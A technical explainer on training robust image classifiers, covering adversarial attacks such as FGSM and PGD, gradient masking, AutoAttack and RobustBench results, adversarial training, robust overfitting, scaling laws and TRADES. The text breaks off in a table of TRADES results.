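# Adversarial training, robustness distillation and robustness regularisation: three ways to train robust classifiers

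## Robust classifiers and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which researchers train by adjusting the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A network trained this way can label about 95% of new pictures correctly and still get nearly all of them wrong once someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A robust classifier still gives the right label after such alterations. Three families of training methods aim to produce one. Adversarial training uses altered pictures as training examples, robustness regularisation penalises the network's sensitivity to its input, and robustness distillation trains a network to match the outputs of another network that is already robust. All three modify the same ordinary loss function.

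### From pixels to a loss

For an input x and K possible classes, the last layer of the network produces K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, called logits. The largest logit decides the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. The loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the average loss falls. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (the input gradient), and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

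A logistic classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, and weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) is small enough to work through by hand. For an input x with correct label y, the score is s = w·x, the probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)). If x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and y = +1, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, the correct class gets probability 0.711, and the loss is 0.341.

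### Adversarial examples and the threat model

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The changed images also tended to cause errors in other networks, including ones with different layers or different training data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose an attacker may change every input value by at most ε. To reduce a linear score as much as possible, the attacker shifts each value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, which then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.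 With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score falls by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single value changes by more than ε. In the three-weight example with ε = 0.1, the score can fall by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 input values instead of three.

Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on the threat model, which is what the attacker knows and may do. The usual choice is a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and all the weights and may add any perturbation δ whose size stays within a budget ε. Size is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard,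 sets the budgets at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 allows each colour channel of a pixel to change by up to eight steps.

Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets includes perturbations that the other excludes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, while changing a single value by 0.4 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is more than twelve times the ℓ∞ limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. Both budgets also leave out rotations, colour shifts and much else that a real attacker might try. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

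Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. An attack can exhibit failures but cannot show that none remain, so the count is an upper bound on the true figure. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, is a lower bound.)

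### FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. In the worked example the gradient is (−0.578, 0.289, −0.145), so the attack lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by the same amount. At the attacked input, (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), the score drops to 0.55 and the probability of the correct class to 0.634, while the loss rises to 0.455. The classifier still predicts the correct label. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more.

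For a deep network it is only an approximation, since the gradient at x describes the loss near x and may point the wrong way a short distance off. FGSM was designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and not to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

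The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original and keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.04, the first input of the worked example goes from 0.4 to 0.36, 0.32 and then 0.28, which the projection resets to 0.30. Attackers often start PGD from a random point inside the budget and may repeat it from several such points.

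A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.3% clean accuracy and attacked it at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

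### Gradient masking

Running an attack for too few steps can overestimate a classifier's robustness. Gradient masking is a more serious source of overestimation, in which the attack fails because the gradients don't lead it to the harmful perturbations that exist within the budget.

Rescaling the weights is enough to make FGSM fail in the worked example. When the budget is raised to 0.3, FGSM moves the input to (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), where the score is −0.15 and the label is wrong. Multiplying all three weights by 100 changes no decisions, because the sign of the score stays the same. But the score at the original input is now 90, and the probability of the correct class differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. FGSM then returns the input unchanged, and the tester records the prediction as robust, although the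 classifier is as fragile as before.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 model whose input gradients vanished at almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

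Masking was common in the published literature. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that the design of the defence itself produces. They found three mechanisms and built an attack for each:

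- Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The attack runs that step normally on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a method known as BPDA. Where the filter returns nearly what it receives, the identity function will do.
- Some defences add randomness at test time. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
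- Some run a long optimisation loop inside the classifier, and gradients through it explode or vanish. The attack changes variables so that it searches only among inputs which the loop leaves alone.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without the adversarial training that some of them added, four fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55% on MNIST, a far easier dataset of handwritten digits. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscation were forms of adversarial training. One of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its paper's claims.

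Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one; an attack without access to gradients does better than one with it; an attack with an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero; random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed; and a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. The absence of these signs does not show that a defence is sound, although later authors began to treat it as if it did. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued this for defences that inject random noise, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, and Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

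### AutoAttack

Hand-built attacks need an expert for every new defence. To make a test that anyone could run without tuning, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. The second is the same procedure with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct logit and a rival by a second difference of logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged, so the rescaling trick above no longer works against this attack. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

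Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The outliers are the strongest evidence for mixing attacks. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack gave 44.04%, slightly below the original twenty-step PGD figure (Croce and Hein measured a slightly different clean accuracy, so their network may not be identical to the original).

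### What the leaderboard's two columns mean

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every entry and accepts only classifiers that have generally non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop when they classify. These restrictions match the three mechanisms of gradient obfuscation almost one for one. They also exclude some defences that might be sound, but Croce and colleagues accept this bias because no standard test for such defences is reliable.

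Even so, AutoAttack can be too generous to a model that meets the rules. The software raises a flag when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the 2018 warning signs turned into a threshold. The leaderboard also invites outside attacks, and so it prints two figures. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the result of the standard test. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest result from any evaluation so far, AutoAttack included. For most entries they agree to within a few hundredths of a point. In the April 2026 state of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list at RobustBench, these are some entries where the comparison is instructive:

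| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (WideResNet-94-16) | 73.71% | 73.71% | none |
| MeanSparse, added to the top entry | 75.28% | 73.10% | the adaptive PGD attacks, run with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE, added to an older network | 71.28% | 64.20% | attacks computed on the older network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack |

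The middle two rows show add-ons to networks that were already robust. MeanSparse scores 1.6 points higher than its base network in the AutoAttack column but 0.6 points lower in the best known column. The neural ODE also appears to improve on its base network, but its best known figure is lower than the base network's 66.56%. The best known column is safer to compare, though it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and more people have tried to break popular models than obscure ones. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

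### Three routes to a robust network

One more quantity is necessary before the routes can be written down. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k), summed over the classes

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, the clean prediction is (0.711, 0.289) and the attacked prediction is (0.634, 0.366). The divergence is 0.0132 from clean to attacked and 0.0137 with the order reversed. If the first distribution, p, puts all its probability on the correct class, only one term of the sum is nonzero and the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy.

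Write CE for cross-entropy, f for the network in training, x′ for an attacked version of x, and t for a robust teacher network whose weights stay fixed. In outline, the losses are:

- Adversarial training: CE(f(x′), y). The attacked input replaces the clean one, and the correct label stays as the target. (In full this is a min-max problem, with the attacker raising the loss and the training lowering it.)
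- Robustness regularisation: CE(f(x), y) + λ·R(f, x). The ordinary loss on the clean input stays, and R adds a penalty on how much the output, the loss or the gradient changes near x. The number λ sets its weight.
- Robustness distillation: KL(t(x) ‖ f(x′)). The teacher's full output probabilities, or soft labels, replace the single correct class as the target.

Give the third loss a teacher that always puts probability 1 on the correct class, and it becomes the first.

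The boundaries between these methods are also loose in practice. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on the clean input. In the multi-class version that *SORA* (2026) sets out, the penalty is the KL divergence between the clean and the attacked prediction, and finding the attacked input takes ten steps of PGD. The penalty makes TRADES a form of regularisation, but it also attacks inputs during training, and much of the literature classes it as adversarial training. Other penalties use the input gradient and may need no attack during training.

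Most robustness distillation also trains the student on attacked inputs, although *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that students trained only on clean images could acquire most of a robust teacher's robustness. (Defensive distillation, an older technique, did not use a robust teacher.) The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes both robust distillation and gradient regularisation as adversarial training. Sorting methods by what enters the loss separates two choices that this broad category combines: which inputs the network sees during training, and which target its outputs must match.

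## Adversarial training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training replaces each clean training image with the most damaging version of it that an attacker could make within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. Min-max problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

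If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2 (about 0.693), the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. For a deep network of useful size, though, PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so training uses that bound, which does not provide this guarantee.

### One training iteration

Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, breaks the procedure into steps that a student could code directly. With the settings Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one iteration goes like this:

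1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. For each image, start from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and take seven PGD steps of size 2/255.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed. Compute the loss on them with the correct labels, and take its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and move the weights a small step against the average.

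After the weights change, the next pass through the data needs new attacked images, because the previous ones were made for the old weights. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since every pass already gives each image another random start.

The linear example shows what the update does. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, the attacked input is (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), where the margin (the score multiplied by the label) is 0.55 and the loss 0.455. The gradient with respect to the weights is minus the probability of the wrong class times the attacked input:

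−0.366 × (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) = (−0.110, −0.110, −0.183)

A step with learning rate 1 changes the weights to (2.110, −0.890, 0.683). Attacking the new classifier gives the same point, since no weight has changed sign. The margin there is now 0.707 and the loss is 0.401.

An ordinary training step would have used the clean input, giving the gradient (−0.116, −0.058, −0.173). The two updates change the first and third weights by similar amounts. The second weight is negative, which lets the attacker lower the score by raising the corresponding input. Adversarial training moves this weight towards zero by 0.110, compared with 0.058 for ordinary training.

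### Why the gradient at the attacked input is enough

Step 3 holds the attack fixed, although the attack depends on the weights. A full derivative would seem to require differentiating through all seven PGD steps. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, removes that need under certain conditions. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at weights θ and perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

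∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

A small change in the weights may shift the best attack slightly, but because δ* maximises the loss at the current weights, this shift does not change the loss to first order.

We can check this in the linear example, where the worst-case loss has a closed form. The attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−(y·w·x − ε‖w‖₁))). For y = +1, its gradient with respect to w is −0.366 × (x − ε·sign(w)). The term in brackets is the attacked input, (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), and the gradient matches the one from step 3.

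Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. One is that several perturbations may tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary under which any one of them would do: as long as the gradient there is nonzero, stepping against it lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. Cevher, a co-author, teaches the point with a one-line counterexample. Let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that its maximum is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Pick δ = 1, and the gradient is 1, which tells the optimiser to decrease θ. But |θ| goes up whichever way θ moves. The original proof had established that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, which need not hold at a kink. (The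 linear classifier has the same kink wherever a weight is exactly zero, because the attacker is then indifferent about that input.)

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method that computes many maximisers and combines them into a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But plain PGD training did better on networks with the usual components (ReLU activations and batch normalisation), and they acknowledge that current theory can't explain why. The error in the proof therefore limits what one can claim about PGD training, but apparently has little effect on how well it works.

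A second difficulty is that PGD may stop at a point that is not a maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in that case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the version of the theorem that covers networks that are not differentiable everywhere, but this version still requires at least one optimal attack. If PGD returns the wrong point, the computed gradient can be zero, and training then stalls while the worst-case loss is still high.

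Mądry and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it. The theorem therefore applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the update at least makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found. Their better argument is an experiment in which they started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the budget, but the losses there were tightly clustered with no outliers. If better maxima exist, gradient methods rarely find them. AutoAttack's later result on CIFAR-10 was within two percentage points of their own PGD figure, which suggests that they were roughly right about their own network.

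### Attacks that are too weak for training

The inner attack can still be bad enough to ruin the result. Mądry and colleagues also trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It classified 90.3% of clean images correctly, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The network did better on attacked images than on clean ones because FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them. (Later single-step methods avoid this collapse with some care, and their appeal is cost.)

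A subtler weakness is that PGD maximises cross-entropy in the inner problem, which is only an upper bound (up to a constant factor) on the classification error the attacker wants to cause. In an example from Cevher, a network classifies a picture of a dog into one of four classes. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), with dog first, and the network gets the label wrong. Another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), and the network is still right. The cross-entropy is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so maximising it selects the perturbation that fails to change the label.

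The proposed remedy, BETA, runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, trying to raise that class's logit as far as possible above the correct class's. The network then trains on the most successful result with ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes, this requires nine attacks per image.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can make networks less robust on test images. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they fit the training set perfectly, so the standard advice is to train them for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy after every epoch, or pass through the training data. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150.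 Shortly after the first cut, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% under ten-step PGD. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

The same pattern appeared on every dataset tested. The figures below are for ℓ∞ attacks, and the final value is an average over the last five epochs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

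| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the decline was smaller under an ℓ2 budget, from 71.6% to 68.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak without preventing the decline.

The remedy is to stop early. Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy would leak information about the test set, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on that set. No other method they tried on its own did better. With penalties on the size of the weights, final robust accuracy was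 47.0% or less. Cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, reached 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 50.9%.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, which researchers generally took for a large improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on using an early checkpoint, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% when they ran the public code to the end. With early stopping and the same architecture and attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7%. The two methods also score similarly under AutoAttack on RobustBench, with 53.42% for early-stopped PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES, though the PGD network is wider. Robust accuracies reported before 2020 may therefore reflect the stopping point as much as the method.

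Excess network size alone does not explain this kind of overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained networks of increasing width, the gap between the best and final checkpoints persisted at every width, yet the widest networks reached the highest robust accuracy at their best checkpoints. One later explanation is that the network memorises training images it cannot learn robustly.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that training against the BETA attack eliminates robust overfitting. In Cevher's figures for CIFAR-10, it nearly does. Under forty-step PGD, the accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell from 45.91% at its best to 39.45% at the end of training, while that of a BETA-trained network fell from 45.22% to 45.00%. But the two methods' peak accuracies hardly differ. Under one of AutoAttack's stronger versions of PGD, they are 44.36%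 for PGD training and 44.32% for BETA. Early stopping therefore achieves about the same robustness with one attack per image instead of nine.

### Why robust learning needs more capacity and more data

A robust classifier has to give the right answer throughout a small box around each image, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to be right on the image itself. A simple boundary that separates the images may cut through many of the boxes. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to bend more, and small networks may be unable to represent it. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same digit for every image, although networks of that size learned to classify clean digits without trouble. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy from 79.4% to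 87.3%.

Data was the tighter constraint on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Rice and colleagues clearly beat early stopping alone only by adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Combined with early stopping, the extra data raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) showed in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that, with very little data, adversarial training can even leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training does, at least for a class of visible perturbations.

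Generated images can take the place of collected ones. Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained on 100 million synthetic images. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used at most 50 million, drawn from a better generator. (A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps.) Four RobustBench entries share one architecture, WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, and so give a fair idea of what the images contribute:

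| Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 57.14% |
| With extra images from outside CIFAR-10 (same work) | 65.87% |
| With 100 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 70.69% |

Image quality seems to matter a great deal, though the training recipes also changed, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. On a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, the 20 million images of Wang and colleagues gave 67.31%, compared with 63.38% for the 100 million of Gowal and colleagues. More data can also make up for a smaller network. A ResNet-18 trained on the 100 million images reached 58.50%, ahead of the 267-million-weight network trained only on CIFAR-10.

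### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If more data and larger networks both help, one would like to know how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that take the quality of synthetic images into account. They trained eight WideResNets, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images each. Their seven generator settings differed in FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), which ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The training loss was TRADES, on images attacked with ten PGD steps. One of their formulas for the resulting test loss is

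L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains however large both become. In the full version B and E depend on FID. The fitted floor E is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical images with an FID of zero.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good synthetic images, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the record network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a 79-million-weight network on more images and got 71.59%, almost a percentage point more. Their largest run, which trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%.

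The same laws imply a limit to accuracy. With unlimited weights and unlimited perfect images, only the loss E remains, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs of the time. The record network took just over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude from a single family of architectures calls for considerable caution, and more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The 90% limit might also be an artefact of the fitted curve.

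AutoAttack had left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified by the record network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each labelled all of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 counted as invalid, because the attack had apparently destroyed the evidence for the original label. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the humans agreed on the same wrong class, and the team describes these as clear pictures of something else. A perturbation of 8/255 is small for each pixel, but on a 32 × 32 image, an attack guided by a robust network can use it to make one animal look like another.

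Assuming the humans would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. With the invalid images removed, human accuracy rises to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%. The close agreement between a curve fit and three raters is only suggestive. The raters were not independent of the project, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness. The invalid images are stronger evidence because anyone can inspect them, and they show that part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% is a fault of the test.

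### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2018 to 2026

RobustBench puts the whole development on one scale. The figures here are best known robust accuracies for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 (0.031, a shade less, for TRADES), and the years are those of publication:

| Year | Entry | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD training | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | TRADES | 53.08% |
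| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 extra images, labelled automatically | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, extra images | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million better generated images | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images, size set by scaling laws | 73.71% |

The highest-scoring entry that lists neither extra nor generated images reaches 58.09%. Training on CIFAR-10 alone can therefore achieve about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2018. The other 16 have come only with more images, usually combined with a larger network.

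Progress on the list then slowed, and in April 2026 the top entry was still the one from 2024. Adding MeanSparse to that network, or to another on the list, did not produce an advance. With the add-on, the top network scored 75.28%, but this fell to 73.10% under adaptive attack. The result was worse on the other network, which had scored 71.07% without MeanSparse. With it, the network scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but only 68.94% under the adaptive attacks.

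*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats the method of Wang and colleagues as the state of the art and builds on it. It uses the diffusion model a second time, by training the classifier to align its internal representations with those of the diffusion model. The paper reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Norms and budgets outside the training set-up

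All these networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of one size, and the leaderboard tests them on the same kind. Their robustness carries over to smaller budgets, which allow only a subset of the same perturbations, but it isn't guaranteed at larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply just past that value. They also found that its first layer had become a set of thresholds, which ignore any change that leaves a pixel below a fixed level but stop protecting the network once perturbations exceed a certain size.

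The linear example also shows why a change of norm matters. An ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and an ℓ2 attack with the same budget lowers it by 0.1 times their Euclidean length. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) and (3.5, 0, 0) have the same absolute sum, so the ℓ∞ attack lowers both classifiers' scores by 0.35. The ℓ2 attack lowers the first classifier's score by 0.23 and the second's by 0.35. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore does not favour the first classifier, even though it withstands ℓ2 attacks better.

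Measurements on strong networks are scarce. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard and reports that their worst-case gap across several norms averages 23.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 between networks. If that is right, a network with 70% robust accuracy on the leaderboard would keep less than 50% against an attacker who can choose the norm. The figure needs checking, however, because the paper's list of networks credits the 71.07% entry to the wrong work and gives 64.58% for a network that RobustBench has at 60.73%.

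Perturbations with no size limit are a harder test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) overlaid ImageNet photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns. People could still recognise the photographs easily, with six volunteers staying above 93% accuracy on a ten-class subset even at the strongest setting. They then fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks with such patterns on some of the training images. The networks became more robust to the patterns, including ones with a different geometry from those in training, but not to patterns in new colours.

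## Penalising the difference between clean and attacked predictions

A network can misclassify an attacked image because it would have misclassified the clean image too, or because the attack changed a correct answer. Plain adversarial training uses one loss for both failures. TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues, separates them and lets the user set their balance.

### Natural error and boundary error

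The method starts from a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can change their predicted label.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show that lowering one of the two errors can raise the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between −1 and +1 in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of an edge, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

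Both errors are counts, which give training no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth upper bound. The bound on the boundary error measures the largest change in the prediction within the budget. For several classes, in the form most later work uses, the loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where the maximum is over all attacked inputs x′ within the budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested how tight the two-class bound is on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s. The bound exceeded the robust error by 0.006 to 0.007, a gap they call very small, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large. The theory is more useful for motivating the form of the loss than for predicting a network's robustness.

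### The inner attack and the weight β

PGD training searches for the input with the highest loss on the correct label, whereas TRADES searches for the input whose prediction differs most from the clean one. At the clean input, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.001) before the first PGD step. Because the penalty doesn't use labels, it also works on unlabelled images.

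The search for a damaging perturbation is essential. Zhang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with an older penalty that compares the clean prediction with the prediction under random Gaussian noise. The network reached 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

The weight β sets how much a change in the prediction costs relative to an error on the clean image. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again under twenty-step PGD, they measured:

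| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
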